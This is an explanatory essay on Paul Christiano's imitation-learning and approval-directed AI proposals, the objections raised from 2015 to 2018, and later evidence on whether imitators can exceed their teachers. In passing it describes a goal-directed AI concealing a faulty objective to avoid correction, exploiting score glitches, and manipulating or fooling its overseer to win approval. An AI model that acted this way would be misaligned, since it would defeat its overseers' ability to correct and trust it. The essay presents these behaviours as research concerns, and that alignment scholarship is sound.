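# Can AI that imitates humans or seeks their approval be both safe and competitive? The objections of 2015–2018 and what became of them

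## What were the imitation and approval proposals, and what were they supposed to achieve?

Imitation learning and approval-direction are two designs for an AI system that does useful work without pursuing a goal of its own. An imitation learner predicts what a particular person would do in its place and does it. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects that person would rate highest after thinking it over. Both ideas were developed between 2014 and 2018 by Paul Christiano, a researcher with a doctorate in learning theory who went on to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). He hoped that one of them, or a mixture, would let people build very capable AI that still did what they wanted. A few other researchers doubted the designs would work, for somewhat different reasons, and argued with him about it in blog posts and comments.

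### The worry about goals

A goal-directed agent chooses its actions for their expected effect on some outcome. In 2014 most writers on AI safety assumed that powerful AI would take this form and asked which goals would be safe to give it. But any short statement of a goal leaves out nearly everything else people care about. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would welcome a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but not one to build robotic laboratories everywhere and damage the biosphere with rapid experiments. An objective that mentions only the cure permits both plans.

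More ability can make this worse. A system that plays a video game for a high score will exploit a glitch instead of playing properly once it can find one that earns more points. If it also understands that its programmers would fix a faulty objective, it has a reason to hide the fault, because after the fix it would stop pursuing its current objective.

Christiano's suggestion was to drop the goal and let a person's judgement of each single action do the steering.

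### The copycat

The simplest way to do that is to copy the person. Christiano called such a system a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*, which survives in a copy on the wiki Arbital. It is not obvious what a person would do "in the AI's situation", because people don't have wheels or receive a stream of sensor data. Christiano imagined the user operating the machine by remote control, with commands in the same format as the machine's outputs. The AI learns to predict those commands from the readings available to it.

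When a person would do a job badly by remote control, the learner can imitate someone who already has help from another AI. For example, one program could handle a robot's basic motions while a human combines them into a task, and the new system would learn to combine them as the human does. The learner can also use most of the ordinary tools of AI to make its predictions. Running a planning algorithm, for instance, helps it predict which plan a competent engineer will choose.

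AI systems already routinely copied people, though few researchers described their work that way. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. The new idea was to use imitation as a safety strategy for far more capable systems.

Copying is attractive because a copycat, in Christiano's phrase, "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. It also means nobody has to write down what humans value. But the safety guarantee depends on the copy being accurate, and Christiano himself judged plain copying "ultimately seriously flawed" because realistic machines cannot match a human exactly.

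### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano proposed his other design earlier, in *Approval directed agents* (2014), which describes a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano later put this more formally in *Abstract approval-direction*: the agent picks the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider *a* a good action upon reflection. Hugh is the overseer, a term for anyone, with or without AI help, whose behaviour the system copies or whose ratings guide it.

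Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each action, so Hugh can oversee many agents without being present, and Arthur can act in a fraction of a second on a judgement that would have taken Hugh several hours. The imagined Hugh may have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He could also rate smaller steps, such as each of a chess program's choices about which line of play to explore next, rather than its final move. Christiano needed all of this because Arthur takes only actions that look good to both itself and Hugh, which could limit it to Hugh's level.

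The ratings run from 0 to 1 because Arthur will usually be unsure what Hugh would say, and how Hugh uses the scale affects what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives despite the risk of a collapse. Christiano proposed that Hugh should reward what was sensible on the information Arthur had, or punish a disastrous crossing heavily and needless caution only a little. If needless waiting still earned 0.995, for example, the expected rating for waiting would be slightly above 0.995, against 0.99 for driving, and Arthur would wait.

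Arthur needs some way to predict what Hugh would think of an action. In the easy case, Arthur contains a question-answering system that understands ordinary language, and the programmer asks it what Hugh would say about the action after a few hours' thought. In a harder case, Arthur has only labelled examples. Hugh occasionally rates an action, sometimes one Arthur did not take, and Arthur learns to predict how Hugh would rate other actions. Christiano was less comfortable with learning from examples and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

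One reader of Christiano's *Recent AI safety work* asked whether Arthur was anything more than an upload, a computer emulation of Hugh's brain. Christiano replied that Arthur no more simulates Hugh than a goal-directed agent simulates the universe. Arthur makes estimates, which can be good or bad, and a programmer can build a poor version now and a better one later. Hugh can also use Arthur's help to decide what to approve of, which an upload working alone could not do.

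In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano thought approval suited weak reasoners better, because they are unlikely to fool the overseer, and imitation suited very powerful ones better, because they can imitate a person convincingly. He expected real systems to fall awkwardly in between, able to manipulate a person but still unable to imitate one.

In *Act-based agents*, Christiano grouped the imitation and approval proposals under the name "act-based agents", a term he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The group also includes narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All of these agents serve what the user wants done now. For example, a chess player has preferences about the next move, winning the game, what colleagues will think of the win, and living a fulfilling life. An act-based agent serves preferences at or near the first of these. Christiano conceded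 that he could not say exactly what made a preference "narrow", or how far along such a series an agent could go before it stopped being safe.

### What Christiano hoped for, and what worried him

One hoped-for advantage of approval-direction was that it would avoid locking in early mistakes. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal might never correct it on its own, and the same could be true of a bad decision theory or bad starting assumptions about probability. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, has few such commitments. When something unforeseen happens, it does what Hugh, its overseer, would approve of in that situation. If Hugh would approve of a change to Arthur's reasoning, or even to the choice of overseer, Arthur can make it.

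Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated every proposal superficially, Christiano thought Arthur would behave lackadaisically and somebody would soon notice, whereas an agent with a misspecified goal would work against its users and conceal the problem. But sloppiness in all of Arthur's work is a milder failure than Hugh giving top marks to one harmful action because he has misunderstood it. Christiano saw that case too, and wrote in the same post that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find such actions and take them.

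Christiano's argument for robustness in *Act-based agents* was broader. He argued that even an agent with only the vaguest understanding of people can work out that they would not approve of being killed, would not kill themselves in the agent's place, and do not want to die. If its picture of the user is wrong but roughly right, it will still ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, which gives the user the chance to correct the remaining errors. Christiano compared the target to a huge crater of good-enough behaviour around the ideal, with designers only needing to land somewhere inside it.

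Christiano ends the approval post with his doubts. He did not know whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one in general, or only if the overseer were already extremely powerful. He also did not know whether anyone could define approval through examples alone, without a vocabulary that the programmers and the machine already shared. He was "cautiously optimistic" about both. He thought the most important question was probably about Arthur's internal workings. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur may perform a calculation because it expects the calculation to help, and a system that does things because they help has goals. Christiano hoped that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed too, but guessed that whether this was realistic would depend on how AI turned out.

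### The recipe for scaling up

An overseer working alone cannot judge, or demonstrate, what is beyond the overseer's understanding. Both designs therefore needed what Christiano called bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI helps to oversee the next. The recipe has two steps. Amplification makes a stronger but slower system by letting the overseer work with many copies of a weaker agent. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce what the slow system does. Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, wrote the loop compactly, with H for the human and A[n] for the agent after n rounds:

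A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Suppose A[0] can only answer simple questions about one page of text, and Hugh wants to know whether a two-hundred-page inspection report gives grounds for closing a factory. He gives one page to each of two hundred copies of A[0], reads their answers, asks further questions, and reaches a verdict by evening. Hugh and the copies together are the amplified system. They do this for many reports, and training on the results produces A[1], which reaches a verdict on a whole report in seconds. Hugh then uses two hundred copies of A[1] to answer a question about an entire industry. A human takes part in every round, and the questions get larger each time.

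Christiano offered AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a model for how this might work. Yudkowsky explained in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that searching through possible continuations is a slow way to improve on a neural network's first impression of a position. The network can learn to reproduce much of what a short search found, and a new search that starts from the improved network gets further. The rules of Go settle who has won, but no rule settles whether Hugh's verdict on the factory was right, so the recipe depends on its assumptions. Besides a training step that works, Armstrong listed two: amplification must keep the system aligned, which critics came to dispute, and at least some human experts must be able to keep amplifying until the system is as capable as anyone could want.

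ALBA (algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization), which Christiano proposed in February 2016, was an early and fairly explicit version of the recipe. In Armstrong's summary (2017, *ALBA*), a human trains a reward for a limited agent. That agent is then given more capacity, which makes it slow but powerful, and it computes the reward for the next fast agent, and so on. The training signal is therefore approval. "Iterated distillation and amplification", or IDA, is the later name for the general loop, in which the fast model can learn either by imitation or from ratings. Yudkowsky treated the ALBA and IDA write-ups as descriptions of a single approach.

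### Aligned and competitive

Much of the later argument depends on the terms "aligned" and "competitive", for which Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, gave working definitions at the start of 2017. An AI system is aligned if it pursues some mixture of what different people value and does not significantly pursue anything else that could shape humanity's long-term future. It is competitive if it is nearly as efficient as the other AI systems people could build, aligned or not.

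Christiano wanted AI to be both safe and competitive. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he called a safety scheme scalable if AI systems built with it become robustly more helpful as they become more capable. A scheme can fall short of that without ever doing anything alarming. Christiano wrote that the difficulty with scaling up imitation was that the techniques "may simply stop working and so be replaced or augmented". If an imitator can do half of what a reward-seeking system can do, some company or government will eventually run the reward-seeking system, and the imitator's harmlessness will not have protected anyone. Taylor and colleagues likewise warned of large gaps between what people can achieve safely with machine learning and what they can achieve efficiently.

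Developers could agree not to use the dangerous version. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano’s research agenda* (2017), Taylor thought powerful actors could coordinate, and criticised Christiano for assuming otherwise. Christiano answered that his case didn't need that assumption, because an actor who stood to gain from unrestrained competition would stay out of any agreement unless the others offered extremely generous terms or used force. Still, he described alignment as a first line of defence or a complement to regulation, and granted that good coordination could make up for technical weakness. The usefulness of a safe but somewhat inferior system therefore depends on how well developers coordinate.

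### Who argued with whom

The approval post appeared on Medium in 2014, and Christiano brought it to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI risk debate took place. The posts on mimicry followed; Arbital's copy of *How common is imitation?* is dated 4 February 2016. By then Yudkowsky was already arguing about systems that predict a person's answers instead of asking for them. On 31 December 2015 he agreed on Arbital that such a system would add no new catastrophes if its predictions were accurate, "so long as nothing goes wrong" (Yudkowsky, 2015). One possible problem was that a person who had never actually seen the previous ninety-nine simulated questions might behave differently from one who had.

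In the comments on *Act-based agents*, Christiano reported that Yudkowsky also objected to the crater argument, but said that he himself was unimpressed by the objection. Ryan Carey, another safety researcher, added that the argument might hold for actions typical of humans but not for a system that searches for the best-scoring action.

ALBA came out that February. MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda on 27 July 2016 in *New paper* (2016). Two of the agenda's eight research topics, robust human imitation and informed oversight, drew directly on Christiano's posts, so the critics included people who were working on the same designs. Taylor's account of the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI was out by 16 February 2017, when MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) referred to it. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published his criticism of ALBA the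 same year, and MIRI held a workshop on Christiano's agenda, according to its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017).

Taylor's further post, on ALBA, had appeared by 20 August 2017. In the comments Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, asked Christiano how anyone could trust a reasoning process that contained an opaque, machine-learned imitation of a human. Christiano asked in return whether a careful reasoner must also refuse to use a toaster until they have a philosophical understanding of how its engineer designed it.

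The argument was busiest in the spring of 2018. Christiano offered money for objections to his own scheme in *Prize for probable problems* (2018). The largest award listed, $5,000, went to a post by Wei Dai, and the discussion around it, on the difficulty of learning corrigibility (roughly, a system's readiness to let people correct it) in small pieces. Armstrong's longer critique, of amplification and distillation, was out by 30 March. Yudkowsky wrote his critique on 16 March, and it was public by 23 June, when MIRI's *June 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. In those replies, Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, but he did not understand why Yudkowsky seemed to think they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch.

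## Does learning from a human cap a machine at human ability?

Four years before the exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano raised a simpler doubt about his own designs, which was that a machine that learns what to do from a person may never do it better than that person. In the version of *Approval directed agents* preserved on Arbital, he wrote that the quality of decisions made by Arthur, the machine, is limited by Arthur's ability or that of Hugh, the person, whichever is lower.

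Suppose Arthur is playing chess and works out that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in nine moves. Hugh, a club player, would see only a lost queen. Arthur predicts that Hugh would rate the sacrifice 0.05 and a quiet retreat 0.8, so it retreats. A program that played to win would have sacrificed the queen. A machine that imitated Hugh would also retreat, because that is what Hugh would do. Either the approval-seeker or the imitator may be quicker and cheaper than Hugh, but it plays no better than he does. Christiano called it a serious problem if Arthur could not use all of its intelligence, but one that designers could fix by trial and error.

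He saw the same limit in the whole family of designs. In "Act-based agents", a post on Arbital, he wrote that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user", and he thought this was in some sense why they were robust. If people cannot understand how an action would help them, the agent does not take it. But then the agent acts wisely only if its users are wise and roughly its intellectual peers.

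Machine learning already had a precedent in "apprenticeship learning", a method Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Christiano explains it in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* as a contest between two programs. One looks for a scoring rule that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from everything the other, the learner, has tried so far. The learner then searches for behaviour that scores well under that rule, and the two repeat this until no rule can distinguish the learner from the expert.

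The rules are weighted sums of measurable features. In chess, the features might be the number of pieces a player captures, the number the player loses and the number of moves. Once the learner matches the expert's average on all three, it also matches the expert's average on every weighted sum of them, including whichever one measures good play. The learner therefore plays as well as the expert, but Christiano noted that it never does better and that it also reproduces every quirk of the expert's that the features can measure.

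He added that many safety researchers had taken no interest in mimicry because it seemed unable to scale past human level. He found this argument plausible but not quite right.

### Christiano's replies

"Human level" depends on which human performance the machine learns from. Hugh chooses better chess moves after three hours' analysis than at a glance, and far better ones with a chess engine. A machine that exactly copied Hugh using the engine would beat one that exactly copied Hugh choosing at a glance nearly every time. Each of Christiano's replies raises the standard of the performance that the machine learns from.

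One way to exceed Hugh's usual ability is to give him more time to think, which takes little of his actual time if he only deliberates hypothetically. At three hours a move, a forty-move game would take Hugh 120 hours, but Arthur could play it in a minute by predicting the moves Hugh would choose. Most players find better moves in three hours than in three minutes, but time alone does not turn a club player into a grandmaster. Arthur also has to learn what Hugh would conclude after long deliberation. Each real example takes three hours to produce, so designers will be tempted to train on quick ratings and hope that the predictions carry over. Christiano himself pointed out that a person who thought for long enough might come to care less about the real world, or decide that they were living in a simulation. He was more comfortable with deliberation that lasted a few hours.

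Hugh can also rate something smaller than a move, such as the choice of which line to examine next. Christiano argued that if Arthur makes billions of such choices a second, and Hugh hypothetically thinks about each in depth, the resulting system can be much smarter than Hugh. Ordinary chess programs support his argument. Their programmers understood each step of the search, such as dropping a line that loses a rook for nothing, but could not have found the moves that millions of such steps produced. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. However, the method needs steps that Hugh can judge individually and that reliably add up to a good decision. They add up in chess because checkmate gives a definite result, which few decisions in business or politics have.

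Rating small steps also gives up some of the safety that Christiano claimed for act-based agents. *Act-based agents* offered the reassurance that people would understand how each action helped them. But Christiano accepted that an agent built from approved steps might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and called this a feature. In chess, for example, Hugh may approve of every line Arthur examined and still not know why Arthur sacrificed its queen.

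Giving the overseer better tools works more directly. With a chess engine, Hugh can see that the sacrifice leads to mate in nine, so he gives it the highest rating. Arthur expects this and plays it. But the engine is now doing the chess analysis, and Hugh adds little beyond his trust in it. This is fine if a good and harmless tool already exists. Otherwise somebody has to build one, which again raises the question of how to build it safely.

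Christiano also allowed the imagined Hugh the benefit of hindsight, which creates a different problem. If Hugh rates moves after seeing how the game ended, he will reward the sacrifice without understanding it, because it won. Arthur's expected rating then depends on the result, so Arthur chooses moves for their expected effect on the result, as a goal-directed agent does. This raises the limit on Arthur's ability, but only by partly turning Arthur back into the kind of machine that Christiano wanted to replace.

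He did not think users had to keep pace with their machines. According to *Act-based agents*, it would be enough if a person could evaluate in a few days a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds, and users could delegate this evaluation to people they trusted, such as engineers at Google. He thought the arrangement needed to work only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then.

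In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he replied on imitation's behalf that the person giving the demonstrations can use AI too. The apprenticeship post concludes more generally that the resulting performance "can radically exceed human capabilities". Suppose Hugh has a chess rating of 1,500 and a program copies him perfectly but answers in a millisecond. Hugh can consult the copy about thousands of positions several moves ahead and choose the line that turns out best. If he plays at 1,800 with this help, a second program can learn to copy the assisted Hugh, and he can then work with that one. These steps are called amplification and distillation. The Go program AlphaGo Zero later improved by a similar loop, in which its network learned to reproduce the results of its own search.

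The loop helps only if Hugh with his copies outplays Hugh alone and the next copy keeps most of the improvement. If the second program reaches only 1,500, the extra work is wasted. Christiano suspected that imitation could make full use of whatever AI abilities were available, but called this a big open question.

The ceiling objection therefore fails as a matter of logic. An imitator cannot be expected to outperform its demonstrator, but the demonstrator need not be limited to what an unaided person can do. Experiments are needed to show how far this process can raise a machine's ability in practice.

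### Go with and without human games

The best-known comparison comes from Go. The first AlphaGo included a network trained to predict expert moves from records of human games. Its developer, DeepMind, then improved the network through self-play and combined it with search, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It started from random play with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

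AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play, reached a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. On that scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues also trained a comparable player to predict the moves in human games. The imitator began stronger and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

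The match against Lee shows that starting from imitation need not hold a system at human level, since AlphaGo started that way and then improved by other means. The comparison in the 2017 paper is stronger evidence against training by imitation alone, because the system that predicted human play more accurately was the weaker player. However, Go is well suited to self-play. Its rules determine who won each game, so a program can generate as many correctly labelled examples as its developers can pay for.

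### Imitators that beat the players they copied

In chess, imitation alone has produced networks that play better than the people whose games they learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. The games came from a pool of about a billion, with one network limited to players rated up to 1,000, another to 1,300, and a third to 1,500. The training data contained only the written moves and the result of each game, without the rules or a picture of the board, and no training rewarded the networks for winning.

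The networks with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500. The third did not exceed the players it learned from. The ratings come from 300 games per network against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, so they are comparable with human ratings only to the extent that Stockfish's estimated ratings are accurate. Still, a gain of several hundred points is too large to dismiss as noise.

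The result is surprising because Zhang and colleagues also proved that a perfect imitator cannot do this if it samples its moves faithfully. Suppose *k* players supplied the data, each equally likely to have supplied any given position. If f₁(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the first player makes move *y* in position *x*, and so on for the others, the imitator's probability is the average:

f(*y*|*x*) = [f₁(*y*|*x*) + … + f_k(*y*|*x*)] / *k*

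The faithful imitator's expected score is then the average of the players' expected scores, so it cannot be higher than the best player's.

The networks got past this limit through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a network chooses each move as often as it predicts players would. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most likely move, which is in effect a vote among the players. Imagine a position in which every player finds the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the network would also be right 40 per cent of the time. Near 0, it would almost always be right, because the right move is more common than any single blunder.

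Most of the gain came in a small share of positions, where an individual player might have made a mistake that lost the game. In test games with the 1,000-rated network, lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The network chose the move the engine rated best 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6. Voting works only if players make different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues found less variety of moves in common positions as the rating cap went up. They suggest this is why the third network gained nothing.

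By the same arithmetic, if 60 per cent of the players fall into one trap, the low-temperature imitator falls into it every time. It also never plays a move that no player would consider. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. But their proof about faithful imitators assumes that strong and weak players are equally likely to have supplied any position. If endgame specialists supplied the endgames and opening specialists the openings, a faithful copy could be a better all-round player than any of them. People who write about medicine or bridge-building are to some extent specialists of this kind, so a model that copies their collected writing may reproduce more knowledge than any one of them has.

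### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Today's language models also begin as imitators. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human text, and call the result a base model. They then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the model often attempts a problem several times without a human demonstration, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage may add abilities that imitation failed to supply, or it may only bring out abilities that the base model already had but that were not apparent.

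Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. They compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest school-level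 problems and found at least one sound attempt for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved.

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. A user who asked only once would conclude that the model could not solve it, and even after 256 attempts the user would still need a way to recognise the right answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would work with enough attempts, so what the base model "could already do" depends on how many attempts count as reasonable.

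One comparison in their paper bears on Christiano's reply about demonstrations. A model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger AI system, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Imitating a better demonstrator, in this case another AI, therefore extended what the model could do.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It averaged 23.5 per cent on a single try, so the problems were not especially hard for it. In a separate run, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which the researchers considered a modest but real gain in reasoning.

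Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact words responsible for reinforcement learning's gains. On 120 problems from an American mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on one attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first choice of next word, or piece of a word, wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, raised the base model's success rate to 18.4 per cent. Only forcing it to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised the rate to 13.2 per cent. Forcing it to write "Wait" at set points made it perform much worse.

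The imitator, the base model, therefore wrote most of each successful solution, but on its own it did not make the few choices that mattered. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems, the trained model 61.4 per cent and the mixture of the two 67.5 per cent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that this does not prove that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

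A simpler experiment shows when reinforcement learning can build something new. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end (40718 becomes 07184), and the other adds three to the first digit (40718 becomes 70718). The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. After reinforcement learning, two of the three still solved none, while the third solved about 48 per cent on a single attempt. The training logs show that the third model had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems before reinforcement learning, so it improved because the training had some successes to reward.

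Qu also gave the models 100 worked examples of combined operations before the reinforcement learning. One model's success rate on a single attempt then rose from 6.4 to 45.2 per cent during training. Its success rate within 64 attempts also rose, from 18.0 to 48.2 per cent, so training had done more than make an existing skill reliable. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, but any method that rewards success needs the model to succeed at least once first, and imitation is one way to make that happen. This fits the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen sequence of training problems can take a model beyond what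 it could solve at the start.

On long tasks, the difference between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable may not matter much. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds more than one time in three. Training that only removed occasional slips would therefore turn a model that almost never proves the theorem into one that often does.

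### Proofs that nobody had written

In mathematics, there are now examples where AI had no human answer to copy. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time, so at a typical moment they focus much less than in the worst case. Human mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every dimension using a newly constructed auxiliary equation, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026). The proof dates from 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day.

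It was one of many such results that year. In May, OpenAI (2026) had announced that a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found better ones for infinitely many values of *n*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten more results, in fields from coding theory to group theory, each of which solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one.

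It is less clear how far these proofs go beyond recombining human ideas. Number theorists already knew the tools that the model used on Erdős's problem, and the surprise was that these tools applied to geometry. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician named Wood complained that ideas very similar to those in an OpenAI proof were already in the literature and that the model had not credited them. Arul Shankar, a number theorist whom OpenAI quotes on the Erdős result, thought the result showed that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas. This dispute matters less for the ceiling objection than it might seem, because many people had access to the same literature and none of them had produced the proof.

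These results refute the claim that a machine which starts by imitating people must stay at their level. They are much weaker evidence about what imitation alone can achieve. Much of the ability of reasoning models comes from large-scale reinforcement learning, as Yue and colleagues say of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and that training rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. It also works best where answers can be checked, as when a computer checks a formal proof line by line. There is no comparable check for advice on whether to close a factory, and for such questions a model still depends mainly on human examples and judgement.

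The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 comes closer to what Christiano had in mind for demonstrations. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it working with the company's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relates Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof ran to 17 million lines of code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checkers by the next day.

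A record of that collaboration would be a much better demonstration than an unaided mathematician could give, and an imitator trained on enough such records would have a higher standard to copy. But Claude was not a pure imitator either. Christiano's loop was supposed to start with a system that only copied Hugh and improve from there, and no one has yet reached results like these that way.

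## What is lost when the copy of a human is not exact?

A perfect copy of Hugh can do whatever he can, and does nothing he wouldn't. No real machine is a perfect copy, because machines and people are good at different things. Christiano worried mainly that an inexact copy would be useless, while Yudkowsky worried that it would no longer be safe.

### The robot that does best by failing

Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, taking about three seconds, and the other 5 per cent of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't move as fast as the person, but it can stack the blocks in ten seconds, or it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failure. Christiano argued that by many natural standards of imitation, the best copy is a robot that always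 fails, even though anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would have it stack them slowly every time.

The simplest such standard is the chance that the robot and the human do the same thing on a given trial. Suppose the robot stacks slowly with probability *p* and otherwise fails. The two match only if both fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × (1 − *p*), so the robot maximises the chance of a match by never stacking the blocks.

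Researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two ways of behaving, P and Q, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(*x*) ln[P(*x*) / Q(*x*)]

where the sum runs over everything that P might do. It measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that P was acting and not Q, if P really was acting. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a robot that always fails, KL(robot, human) is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the sum includes a division by the human's probability of stacking slowly, which is zero, and the divergence becomes infinite. By this standard, a robot that stacks the blocks once in a million trials is infinitely worse than one that never does.

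The order of the two names matters, and most training uses the other order. It minimises KL(human, robot) by scoring the learner on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the human actually did, a method called log loss. Since the robot cannot stack fast, this divergence is infinite whatever it does. Suppose the trainer avoids the infinity by crediting the robot with a tiny fixed probability of stacking fast. Its average score is then

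0.95 × ln(tiny) + 0.05 × ln(probability of failing)

The first term never changes, and slow stacking doesn't appear at all. The robot improves its score only by failing more often.

A third measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For any *p* up to 0.95, it is ½ × [0.95 + *p* + (0.95 − *p*)] = 0.95, so it does not depend on *p*.

| How often the robot stacks slowly | Chance of matching the human | KL(robot, human) | Total variation distance |
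|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 3.0 nats | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.5% | infinite | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.25% | infinite | 0.95 |
| Always | 0% | infinite | 1.00 |

Measured by total variation, a robot that always fails is no closer to the human than one that stacks slowly 95 per cent of the time. Christiano also wrote that failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the human. That is slightly too strong if the observer sees a single trial, because the best guesser is right 97.5 per cent of the time in both cases. Still, a measure that gives the same score to a useful robot and a useless one is little help to a trainer.

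A trainer could fix the example by recording only whether the tower stood. Stacking slowly 95 per cent of the time would then match the human exactly. But somebody has to decide that the tower matters and the speed doesn't. For a complicated job, making those decisions starts to look like describing the goal, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

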